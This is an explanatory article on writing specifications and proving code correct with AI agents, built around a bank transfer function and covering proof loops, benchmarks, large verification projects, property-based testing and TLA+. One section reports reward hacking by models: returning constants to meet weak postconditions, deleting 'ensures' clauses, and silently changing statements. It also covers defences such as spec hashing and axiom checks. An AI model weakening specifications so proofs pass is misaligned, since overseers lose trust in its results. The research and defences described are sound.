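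They also tested their own system, which ties every proof to a separate specification and produces Rust. On one set of problems, 124 of 1,080 fully proved programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On the other, taken from VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. These failures could have come from specifications that miss part of the requirement, or from faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests. The totals don't show how many failures each caused.

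The remaining 1,316 VeriContest programs had a proof and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them, or 40.7%, passed VeriContest's full set of checks, which includes Post2Exe and a comparison of the precondition with a reference. This suggests that a working program often comes with a faulty contract. If an agent later rewrites the function, checking the new version against that contract may miss bugs.

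### Why an agent may weaken the statement

An agent can get a failing proof to pass by fixing the code, finding a better proof or changing what it has to prove. If it is rewarded only for a passing proof, all three get the same reward. Training reinforces whatever is rewarded, so the agent can learn to change what it has to prove without intending to deceive anyone.

Sometimes the specification is already weak and the model exploits it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports examples from training on Dafny tasks. In one task, Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only a non-negative answer, so a program that always returned the same number passed. In others, the postcondition used a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model's program called the helper.

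In other cases the model edits the specification. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) found this mainly in smaller models trained to write proofs for Verus. One deleted the keyword `ensures`, which marks postconditions, so the postconditions became preconditions. Verus could then assume what it was supposed to prove. If nobody filters such proofs out of the training data, the model produces more and more of them.

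Feedback from a tool can have a similar effect without any further training. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges both gave it at least 9 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with several tools including feedback from Lean, produced 198 translations that compiled (87.2%), but only 131 (57.7%) that the judges also accepted. Human reviewers examined the 67 that compiled but that the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 did not state the original claim.

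Zhang and colleagues then varied the tools. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could see Lean's error messages and revise, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but were not accepted also rose, from 9 to 76. Lean's error messages show how to make a statement compile, but they don't show whether the revised statement still means the same thing.

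One of the confirmed errors came from a convention in Lean's mathematical library. The original statement said that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses, and implicitly assumed that the matrices were invertible. The library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix met the Lean version's assumptions and made it false. People who write contracts for code can make similar mistakes when they do not know how their tool treats a special case, such as division by zero.

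Training may encourage this kind of change. Cornish and colleagues altered 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions to make them false, asked eight systems to translate them into Lean, and used a separate AI prover to try to prove the translations. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so a proof means that the system silently corrected the step or changed its meaning. Four models trained specifically for translation often did this, and those that were better at translating valid steps did it more often. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less. Cornish and colleagues think these changes are a likely side effect of training on correct Lean proofs.

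These experiments used mathematics rather than program contracts, but silent correction would cause trouble in software too. For instance, it could hide a conflict between two of the bank's requirements.

The newest models seem to make fewer translation errors. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. More than 94% of their translations compiled, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% of each model's statements. A further review attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to the translations and most of the rest to errors by the judge. These results call for caution because Claude Opus 5.5 carried out part of that review, the textbooks are public and may have been in the training data, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Still, the 30-point gap for the older agent is probably a poor guide to how current models handle short, clearly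 worded statements.

### Protecting and testing the specification

The most direct defence is to stop the coding agent from changing the specification. In the work on Verus proofs, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a text, for each function's specification before and after the model runs. If the hashes differ, the system discards the proof.

A lock has to cover every definition that the contract uses. If the bank's contract refers to a condition called `ValidTransfer`, an agent that can edit that condition's definition can weaken the contract without changing its text. Even a complete lock wouldn't have helped with Cowbell Packing, where the specification was too weak from the start. The agent also needs a way to report that a locked contract is wrong or impossible to satisfy, because it can't correct the contract itself.

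To catch weak specifications earlier, one agent can write the contract from the request, without seeing any code, while another writes the code. This stops the code's author from adjusting the contract to suit its program. Both agents can still read an ambiguous request in the same way, and using models from different companies only partly addresses this. In the textbook study, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, but Zhang and colleagues warn that such agreement is not independent confirmation, because different models tend to make related errors.

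Amster and colleagues apply the same separation to checking. In their tool, claimcheck, one model translates a contract into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array, but the contract described an array without its last element. The first model translated the contract correctly, and the second model detected the mismatch. A model that has just read "remove the first element" is more likely to misread the contract as matching it. When the translating model could see the requirement, the share of faulty specifications that the tool caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

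On the Dafny examples, claimcheck scored 93.1%, averaged over its accuracy on faithful and faulty contracts. A single model that saw both texts scored 84.0%, or 88.9% when it was also given a list of harmless rewrites and common errors. The benefit depends on the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash did about as well in a single step with the list as it did in a version of claimcheck that also showed the judge the contract. All the contracts were short, and they were compared only with the English request, so if the bank's request doesn't mention retries, a contract that ignores them will match it.

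Any AI judge also makes mistakes. It can miss faulty specifications, as in *Verus-SpecGym*, and it can raise false alarms, which become a bigger problem as the writers improve. Let e be the share of specifications that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of good ones that it rejects. Zhang and colleagues give the share of rejections that point to a real error as

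e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose a check misses 10% of wrong specifications and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 30% of the specifications are wrong, 79% of the rejections are justified, but if only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%. A reviewer who looks into a dozen rejections and finds one real fault may well stop reading them.

Altering the program gives more concrete evidence than a judge's opinion. If someone deletes the line of `transfer` that adds money to account b, the verifier should reject the result. If it still reports success, the contract does not require the payment to arrive. A related method is to ask an AI system for a program that does as little as possible while still meeting the contract. Amster and colleagues note that AlphaVerus, a system that generates verified Rust code, tries to write such trivial programs to find contracts that are too weak.

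This method has limits too. Some alterations change the text of a program without changing what it does, so the verifier is right to accept them. The verifier may also reject an alteration only because it failed to find a proof. And the method can only alter code that exists, so if `transfer` has no code for recognising retries, the test won't show that the contract doesn't cover them.

The remaining check is for people to read the specification, and this does find faults. Amster and colleagues report that the researchers behind one benchmark of verified programs read its specifications by hand and judged about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated from the task. But experts also approved the "common elements" specification that an empty list satisfies, and three reviewers scored the faulty statement about matrices 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

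Questions about concrete results, like the ones TiCoder asks, can help here too. A tool could search for an unintended result that the contract allows and ask, for example, whether a transfer of 30 may leave the balances at 100, 50 and 20. But the cases can only involve things the contract mentions, so no case built from the first contract for `transfer` would lead anyone to ask what should happen on a retry.

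## Proving that the code meets the specification

Once the bank has a contract for `transfer` that it trusts, a verifier can try to prove that the code meets it for every permitted input, including the billions that nobody would ever test. Most program verifiers rely on a method that the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published in 1969. Hoare wrote a claim about a piece of code C in this form:

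{P} C {Q}

The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P holds before the code C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards.

### A proof of `transfer`

Without its database and error messages, the function consists of two assignments, where := means "becomes":

1. bal(a) := bal(a) − n
2. bal(b) := bal(b) + n

Let A and B be the balances of a and b before the call. The proof has to show that bal(a) = A − n, bal(b) = B + n, and bal(a) ≥ 0 after the call. The last condition comes from the bank's rule against overdrafts.

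Hoare's rule for assignments is

{Q with E in place of x} x := E {Q}.

Whatever should be true of x after the assignment x := E must be true of E before it. For example, for x ≥ 0 to hold after x := x − 30, x − 30 ≥ 0 must hold before it, so x must start at 30 or more. The proof therefore starts at the end of the code and works backwards from the desired result to what the code needs to produce it.

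| Point in the code | What must hold there |
|---|---|
| After line 2 | bal(a) = A − n, bal(b) = B + n, bal(a) ≥ 0 |
| Between the lines | bal(a) = A − n, bal(b) + n = B + n, bal(a) ≥ 0 |
| Before line 1 | bal(a) − n = A − n, bal(b) + n = B + n, bal(a) − n ≥ 0 |

Working backward, line 2 replaces bal(b) with bal(b) + n, and line 1 replaces bal(a) with bal(a) − n. The last row simplifies to bal(a) = A, bal(b) = B and n ≤ bal(a). The first two are true because A and B stand for the starting balances, and the third is part of the precondition. The clause about other accounts holds because neither line changes them, so the code meets the contract.

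Dafny does much the same automatically. It calculates the condition in the last row, then uses a solver to search for accounts, balances and an amount that satisfy the precondition but break that condition. If the solver shows that there are none, the proof is complete.

The proof never uses the condition 0 ≤ n, which prevents theft. The two lines also satisfy the equations when the amount is negative, so the verifier would have accepted the function even if the bank had forgotten that condition.

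The version that refuses bad requests first tests whether a and b differ and whether 0 ≤ n ≤ bal(a). The verifier checks the two branches separately. In the branch that moves money, it can assume that the test succeeded, so the proof doesn't rely on the caller to ensure that n ≤ bal(a). In the other branch, the balances don't change, as the contract requires.

### When both accounts are the same

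The step back through line 2 changed bal(b) and left bal(a) alone, which is correct only if a and b are different accounts. Suppose the bank drops a ≠ b from the first contract, and a customer transfers 30 from an account holding 100 to that same account. The contract now requires the balance to become both 70 and 130. The two assignments subtract 30 and add it back, so the balance ends at 100 and the code violates the contract.

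If someone repeats the calculation with a single account, the condition before line 1 becomes bal(a) = A − n and bal(a) = A + n. Both can be true only when n is 0, so the solver will find a case like the customer's and the verifier will reject the function.

No function that finishes can meet this contract. A function that ran forever would satisfy the Hoare triple, which only constrains runs that end, so Dafny normally also requires a proof that the code terminates. An agent that keeps rewriting `transfer` will use up its budget without succeeding. Someone has to change the contract, by restoring the precondition, by requiring a refusal, or by deciding that a transfer to the same account changes nothing.

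### Loops need invariants

A verifier can't carry a condition back through a loop in this way without knowing how many times the loop will run. Suppose a payroll function pays k employees from account a by calling `transfer` once for each, with wages w(1) to w(k). Let paid(i) be the sum of the first i wages. After i payments, the following should hold:

bal(a) = A − paid(i)

This is a loop invariant, and the verifier checks it in the same way as a proof by induction:

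- Before the first payment, paid(0) is 0 and bal(a) is A, so the invariant holds.
- If it holds after i payments, the contract for `transfer` guarantees that the next one takes w(i+1) from a. That leaves A − paid(i+1), so the invariant still holds.
- After the last payment it gives bal(a) = A − paid(k), which is the result the payroll function needs.

The verifier must also show that every call meets the precondition of `transfer`. Suppose payroll's own precondition is that the wages total at most A, that no wage is negative, and that no employee is paid into account a. Then paid(i+1) ≤ paid(k) ≤ A, so w(i+1) ≤ A − paid(i) = bal(a), which means the account always has enough money for the next wage.

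A true invariant can still be too weak. An agent might write only bal(a) ≥ 0, which holds after every payment. But the verifier's only information about the effect of earlier rounds is the invariant, and a balance of at least 0 may not cover the next wage. The verifier would reject a correct payroll function until someone supplied the stronger invariant. Finding such invariants used to take much of an expert's time.

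### How an agent arrives at a proof

A coding agent treats a failed proof much as it treats a failing test. It writes the code, along with any invariants and intermediate facts the proof needs, and runs the verifier. If the verifier reports a condition it couldn't prove, the agent revises the code or the proof and tries again until the verifier accepts the result or the budget runs out. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the agent can also see what remains to be proved after each step and search a library for useful facts.

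The loop suits AI systems because a wrong attempt wastes little more than computing time. If a model produces ninety-nine broken proofs and Lean accepts the hundredth, that proof is as good as an expert's. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code, then new, was surprisingly able to complete many complex proof steps in Lean by itself, though it still needed a human "project manager".

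The loop also needs checks to stop the agent from taking shortcuts. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, and it lets users add axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. An agent could finish any task by declaring the theorem an axiom. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) therefore counts a proof only if the original statement is unchanged and the proof depends on no axioms outside the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol then checks the proofs that pass for any that are unfinished or vacuous, and a person re-examines those it flags.

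*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes how agents wrote and repaired Rocq proofs about parts of the C code in liblzma, the compression library inside the widely used xz-utils. Agents could propose changes to a function's contract, but a person had to approve each change before agents updated the other proofs to match. This process produced complete proofs for 22 function bodies.

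### What a failed proof means

The verifier may reject code because it has a bug. It may also reject correct code because an invariant is missing or the solver ran out of time, or because no code could meet the contract. The error message can look much the same in all four cases, so the agent has to find out the cause.

The liblzma proofs exposed a fault in one of the decoders. When the input is empty, the decoder adds zero to a null pointer (one that refers to no memory) and subtracts one null pointer from another. The C standard doesn't define the result, so a compiler may do anything with it. These operations usually do no harm, so an ordinary test would probably have missed the fault.

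If the solver runs out of time, *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) recommends retrying with a longer limit and then adding assertions where necessary. An assertion is an intermediate fact that the prover establishes first and can use afterwards. For the payroll function, an assertion might be paid(i+1) ≤ paid(k).

More computing time doesn't always produce a proof. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems in Lean, and found two that depend on unsolved questions in mathematics. One uses the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Nobody has proved that every starting number eventually reaches 1, so nobody can yet prove that a program which follows the sequence down to 1 always finishes.

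Impossible contracts were common in the same audit. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, failed to prove its programs correct against CLEVER's reference specifications on 57 of the 161 problems. It attributed 42 of these failures to the specification. All 42 problems did have a fault in the specification or in a definition it relied on, and CLEVER's developers accepted the findings.

The most common coding mistake in those specifications was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". In the bank's contract, that would turn "if the account holds enough money, the balances change" into "the account holds enough money and the balances change". The function would then have to guarantee that every customer has enough money, which no code can do.

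One way to tell these cases apart is to run the code on the values from the solver's counterexample. A wrong result means the code has a bug. If the result is right, the verifier probably lacks a fact it needs for the proof, and for a loop, the counterexample may describe a state that the program can never reach. A stronger method is to prove that the code breaks the contract on some permitted input, which rules out the possibility that the original proof failed only because the agent didn't try hard enough.

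### How often agents succeed

In 2025 Bursuc and colleagues published a large benchmark for "vericoding", writing code together with a proof that it meets a given formal specification. Standard language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The gap exists partly because Dafny's solver finds many proof steps automatically, whereas in Lean the model must supply more of them.

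Such rates are hard to interpret without knowing whether the system was given the specification. The vericoding benchmark supplies it, so the system has to write only the code and proof. The same is true of FVAPPS, a set of Lean tasks, and AlgoVeri, which like the vericoding benchmark covers Dafny, Verus and Lean. CLEVER starts from an English description and requires the system to write the specification too. So does VeriContest, which uses Verus and where many proved programs turned out to have faulty contracts.

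CLEVER shows the progress since 2025 most clearly. In its original evaluation, the best systems completed one of the 161 problems from start to finish. Sosso and colleagues ran three newer coding agents on the same problems, with one attempt per problem in each run.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved code against CLEVER's specification (161 problems) | 104 | 105 | 77 |
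| The same, where that specification was sound (78 problems) | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| Completed the whole task by CLEVER's own rule (161 problems) | 59 | 56 | 35 |
| Proved code against its own specification, if valid (157 problems) | 96.2% | 90.4% | 75.2% |

The rise from 1 to 59 overstates the improvement in the models, because the original test used different tools and a ten-minute limit. Claude's 59 also includes problems where it could offer several specifications. But the total understates what the agents can do, because 80 of the 161 reference specifications were faulty. CLEVER requires agents to prove that their specification is equivalent to the reference, which is impossible when theirs is correct and the reference is wrong.

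The second row, where the two leading agents proved about nine programs in ten, is the most reliable measure of proving ability. The 96.2% in the last row depends on which specifications count as valid, and the agents judged that themselves, although the researchers inspected Claude's work. An agent can also often prove that code meets a flawed specification. Claude did so on 34 problems, more often when the flaw had weakened the specification.

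Feedback from Lean appears to matter a good deal. Sosso and colleagues cite earlier results on CLEVER in which leading reasoning models found at most 23.6% of the correctness proofs, even when given working code. Goedel-Code-Prover, a system built for this task, reached 54.0%. The models differ as well as the method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the feedback.

All of CLEVER's problems are single functions adapted from HumanEval, a public set that models may have seen in training. Real software has many functions that depend on each other, and the amount of proof grows quickly. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of Rust with 237,000 lines of Lean, about 14 lines of Lean per line of Rust. The Rust code implements encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and much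 of it belongs to SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library.

Their tool, Aeneas, first translates the Rust program into a mathematical function in Lean. Rust's rules about which part of a program may change a piece of memory make this possible, and they spare the agents most of the reasoning about pointers. The agents wrote the proofs without help. They also helped translate the published encryption standards into Lean, but experts still had to design and review the result. Unlike the encryption code, `transfer` has no published standard to translate.

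Agents could save a lot of labour on proofs. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that a proof in Rocq took the company four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The proof showed that, in a model of a blockchain, any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its fees when it runs, which is similar to the bank's overdraft rule. The company now would not be surprised if agents could do more than 95% of that proof. This is a guess by people who know the proof well, but they have not tested it by repeating the work.

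### Turning fuzz tests into specifications

Much of the software that lacks a formal specification has fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and check for crashes. The entry point of a fuzz test is a small piece of code that takes any sequence of bytes and passes it to a library. The test already implies a specification, that no input should make the library crash, but it can only try some of the inputs.

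In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, used Claude to verify existing software on a scale that would have been impractical by hand. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that they worked on 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (РБК-Украина) describes how Claude turned the fuzz tests into formal specifications and then proved, for 239 entry points, that the code would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs, which apply to compiled machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, and not to the source code that programmers read.

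Smith puts the proofs at 180 million lines and other accounts put them at a billion, though they may be counting different things. Even the lower figure would mean about 750,000 lines per entry point, far more than anyone could read. The number hardly matters for trust in the result, because Rocq checks every step and people need to read only the specifications and assumptions.

The work turned up hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed. In one library, a counter could fall below zero during decompression and cause the program to write outside its memory. A fault in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers rarely try inputs of that size because they rely on running many small ones quickly. Other bugs included a flaw in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a logical error that let a program bypass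 a restriction on loading files. Claude also fixed bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

This approach avoids the hardest part of writing a specification, which is deciding what the code should produce. A specification can require that an image decoder never crash without defining its correct output. Because the proofs don't cover whether the output is correct, they establish much less than proving the contract for `transfer` does. For example, a payment function can be proved never to crash even if it sends every transfer to the wrong customer.

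Anthropic stresses that verified software can still contain errors, because each proof covers only particular properties and inputs under particular assumptions. The programs had to be single-threaded and statically linked (with all library code included in the program's own file), and they ran in a model of Linux rather than on a real system. A bank's payment service would fall outside these limits because it handles many requests at once.

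### The Signal protocol

In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported a proof with a much richer specification. Over four weeks, its researchers used a system of AI agents called AlphaProof Code to verify security properties of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes DeepMind's claim that nobody had formally verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol before, with or without AI.

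The team worked on a version of libsignal, the library the Signal app uses, compiled for 64-bit Arm processors. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the main stages. Agents first wrote Lean definitions of what each processor instruction does and how memory and Linux processes behave. The researchers and agents then wrote the security specifications and about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connected that reasoning to the individual instructions in the compiled library. The agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review.

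Experts also reviewed every specification. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, told WIRED he did not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs. He compared doing so to taking an exam you wrote yourself. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as saying that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications".

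The results cover the first exchange of keys between two people and the mechanism that keeps changing the keys as they talk. They include confidentiality, authentication of the other person, and some protection for messages sent before and after an attacker temporarily gains access to a device. The team found no new vulnerabilities. To check that the system could recognise bad code, they put two previously fixed bugs back into separate copies of the library. In both cases the agents proved that the altered version was insecure, which is much stronger evidence of a bug than a failed attempt to prove it secure.

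The proof covers only part of Signal, so Tom's Hardware goes too far in concluding that "Signal is safe". Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé* points out that the researchers assumed that certain cryptographic functions were secure without verifying their code. They also left out group conversations and the rest of the app. The proof also depends on roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. That is about 0.4% of the size of the proof, but still a lot to read carefully.

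Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli has suggested banks could use such methods to show that their software has certain properties. It is unclear whether a bank could afford this, because Google would not disclose what the Signal analysis cost. The researchers also benefited from Signal's earlier verification of smaller parts of the code, and few banks could offer them anything similar.

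### Keeping proofs working

A proof can stop working even if nobody changes the code. Ochem, chief product officer at the verification tool company AdaCore, wrote and proved some functions for moving data in memory. He used SPARK, a language designed for formal proof. Seven years later, the functions were still correct, but the latest version of the prover could no longer prove them. Provers search for proofs using rules of thumb, and a new version that is better at most problems can be worse at some.

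Ochem knew how to repair the proofs but expected it to take several days, and he put it off for years. In 2026 he gave an agent the code and his old article about it, and the agent repaired the proofs in about an hour with only a few hints. Most of that hour was spent running the prover, not the AI model. He then asked the agent to make the proofs easier to check, and it reduced the prover's time limit from 600 seconds to 120.

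AdaCore has an interest in reporting this result, which comes from a single small project. The code was also unusually well prepared, with contracts that stated what it should do and assertions that explained why it was correct. Still, proving code is among the safest jobs to give an agent, because the worst it can do is fail to find a proof, as long as it can't change the code or the contracts.

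Moving a proof to a different tool takes more work. CompCert, a C compiler verified with Rocq, took six years to build and prove, according to Tom's Hardware. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel moved it to Lean in six weeks. The agents had a finished compiler and proof to follow, so comparing the two periods doesn't show how much easier the work has become. Still, a team that chooses a proof assistant today is probably less tied to it than it would have been a few years ago.

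If the bank rewrites the body of `transfer` to make it faster but keeps the contract, only the proof of `transfer` needs repair. The payroll proof still holds because it uses only the contract.

Suppose the bank adds a fee of 1 per transfer, paid by the sender into the bank's own account. The proof of `transfer` fails, as it should, because a loses n + 1 and a third account gains 1. Once the bank changes the contract to allow this, the payroll proof fails too, because the payroll account must now hold k for the fees as well as enough for the wages. An agent can quickly repair the proof by changing payroll's precondition from paid(k) ≤ A to paid(k) + k ≤ A. Unless someone reviews that change and tells the people who run payroll, they may first learn of it when the last few employees don't get paid.

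## Using the specification in tests, design models and monitors

A specification is useful even without a proof. The bank can use the contract for `transfer` to check thousands of test runs and, with a monitor, real payments. The bank can also check the design of the whole payment system against a requirement that no contract for a single call covers, such as the one about retries. These methods work on software that is hard to verify, such as a payment service with a database and many simultaneous requests, but passing these checks gives weaker assurance than a proof.

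### Property-based testing

A property-based test runs the code on many generated inputs and checks the same property each time. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, divide such a test into a generator, which draws inputs, and an oracle, which decides whether each result is acceptable. If pre is the precondition, f the code and P the property, the test samples inputs x and checks that

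pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)).

A proof would establish this for every x. For `transfer`, the generator picks balances, two accounts and an amount. The oracle is the version of the contract that requires the function to refuse bad requests. The contract determines the correct resulting balances, so nobody has to work them out for each test.

Suppose an agent writes the function like this and forgets to check that the accounts differ:

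1. x := bal(a)
2. y := bal(b)
3. bal(a) := x − n
4. bal(b) := y + n

The code works for two different accounts. But if a customer with 100 in an account sends 30 from that account to itself, x and y are both 100. Line 3 writes 70 and line 4 overwrites it with 130, so the customer gains 30.

Whether a test finds this depends on the generator. If it draws both accounts at random from 10,000, they are the same in one test out of 10,000. Assume every amount is positive and within the balance, so that each such test exposes the bug. The chance that N tests all miss it is

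(1 − 1/10,000)^N.

If a bug affects one in 10,000 randomly generated inputs, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it, and 30,000 tests have about a 5% chance. Hypothesis, the main Python library for property-based testing, runs 100 tests by default, which would miss the bug 99% of the time. More generally, if a bug affects a share p of the generated inputs, about 3/p tests are needed for a 95% chance of finding it.

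Improving the test generator is much more efficient than running more tests. If each test has a 1/2 chance of using the same account twice, ten tests have a 1/1,024 chance of missing the bug. Generating tests from a bank with only three accounts would also work.

The first failure might involve account 7,316, a balance of 48,210 and an amount of 3,977. Hypothesis then shrinks it by trying simpler inputs and keeping those that still fail. In this case, it could get down to one account that holds 1, sends 1 to itself and ends up with 2, which is much easier to debug.

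The oracle can also be too weak, like any specification. A test that checks only for overdrafts would accept the free 30.

### How well agents write these tests

Property-based testing has stayed less common than ordinary testing because people find it hard to think of good properties. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent come up with properties for 100 popular Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, wrote tests, investigated the failures and produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn from the 80% that an AI model ranked highest, and judged 56% valid and 32% worth sending to the maintainers. If the 56% held for all the reports, each valid bug cost about $10 to find. One of the bugs was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did.

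Some tests fail because the property they check is wrong. The agent reported a bug in a function that calculates the date of Easter because the function sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, since the function also supports the older Julian calendar.

Naziri and colleagues used the same agent, now running on Claude Opus 5, to test software beyond Python libraries: databases, compilers and system software. They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected 3. One bug was in cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of cronie's manual and compared cronie's schedules with the model's. It found that a job set for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, could also appear on cronie's schedule for Monday.

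These numbers describe reports the researchers chose to file. When they ran the tests on many more inputs and sampled 30 of the distinct failures, only 9 were real bugs. When a property-based test fails, someone therefore still has to check whether the code or the test is wrong.

Neither study shows how many bugs the agents missed. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. Nine models found between 42% and 83% of them when asked for property-based tests. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81%, but 39% when asked only for a failing test, because it usually stopped after the first bug. The researchers chose bugs that property-based tests could find, so the rates for ordinary bugs may well be lower.

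Many of the misses came from input generators. In a sample of failures, 31% happened because the agent told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% because it drew values from the wrong range. An agent testing `transfer` could easily discard every case where a = b. That is correct if a ≠ b is a precondition, but it hides the bug if the function is supposed to reject such requests.

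The source of the properties also matters. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, tested 25 applications that AI agents had built from written requirements. One testing agent derived its first properties from the requirements before it saw the code, and the other worked from the code alone. The first found 126 candidate bugs with 566 tests, and the second found 113 with 1,384 tests. Only 70 of the candidates were found by both agents. An AI reviewer judged what counted as a bug, although the researchers checked a sample of 25 and agreed with it each time.

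The requirements were most useful where the code contradicted itself. In a chat application, they allowed a member with removal permission to remove someone of equal rank. The server followed this rule, but the code that decides whether to show the "remove" button did not. Both agents noticed the mismatch. The agent that had seen only the code proposed changing the server, which would have made the program consistent but violated the requirements.

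But reading the code also helps agents find bugs. The second agent found more bugs involving malformed input, such as a shopping cart that crashed on a badly formed quantity. When Shukla and colleagues restricted an agent to properties from the requirements, it found fewer bugs than an agent that took its properties from the code.

Writing a contract before the tests seems to help agents find faults, even when they infer the contract from the code. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), agents that wrote a contract first detected 41.1% of faults in a single attempt, against 36.9% for agents that wrote only tests. Over five attempts, the figures were 63.2% and 53.4%. But a contract inferred from the code can repeat the code's mistakes, as in the "remove" button example.

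### Model checking the retry problem

Testing calls to `transfer` one at a time can't find a double payment caused by a retry, because each call does what its contract requires and the fault is in how the phone, the network and the bank interact. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) have used TLA+ for this kind of problem since 2011, according to *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014). TLA+ is a language for describing systems in which several things happen at once, and TLC is the model checker most often used with it.

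A TLA+ model consists of variables, their starting values, and actions that change them. For the bank, the variables are the two balances, the messages on the network, and whether the phone is still waiting for an answer. There are five actions:

- Ask: the customer asks for a transfer of 30, and the phone sends a request.
- Pay: the bank receives a request, moves 30 from a to b, and sends a reply.
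- Lose: the network drops a message.
- Retry: a phone that is still waiting sends the request again.
- Finish: the phone receives the reply and stops waiting.

The model also counts how many transfers the customer has asked for and how many the bank has made. Requirement 3 then becomes the invariant

made ≤ asked.

TLC tries the actions in every possible order and reports a sequence that breaks the invariant:

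| Step | Balance of a | Balance of b | asked | made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 100 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Pay | 70 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Lose (the reply) | 70 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry | 70 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay | 40 | 80 | 1 | 2 |

The total is 120 throughout and nobody is overdrawn, so the first two requirements hold. Request identifiers, which the contract needed too, fix the design. Here r is the identifier that a request shares with its retries, and handled is the set of identifiers that the bank has already dealt with. The Pay action now has two cases:

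- If r is not in handled, then bal′(a) = bal(a) − 30, bal′(b) = bal(b) + 30 and handled′ = handled ∪ {r}.
- If r is in handled, the balances stay the same and the bank sends the reply again.

TLC finds no violation of this version. The bank adds r to the set in the same step that moves the money, and no action removes r, so each identifier can cause at most one payment.

This must be a single step. If the bank moves the money first and crashes before it records r, the retry will pay again. If it records r first and then crashes, the retry gets a success message although no money has moved. Real systems avoid both problems by putting the two changes in one database transaction, which either completes or has no effect. The bank also has to keep identifiers for as long as a retry might arrive. TLC will find these faults only if the model includes crashes and the deletion of old identifiers.

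People check small models because the number of cases grows quickly. Two simultaneous calls to the four-line version of `transfer` above can interleave in 70 ways, three in 34,650 and four in about 63 million. TLC saves work by merging sequences that lead to the same state, but a model with thousands of customers would still be too large to check. A model with one customer and one retry is enough to show the double payment.

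### Checking that the code matches the model

TLC checks only the model, so the bank's code can behave differently even when the design is right. The code can also diverge from the design as programmers change it, a problem that slides by AWS (2023) list among the weaknesses of TLA+. Conformance is the evidence that the code behaves like its model.

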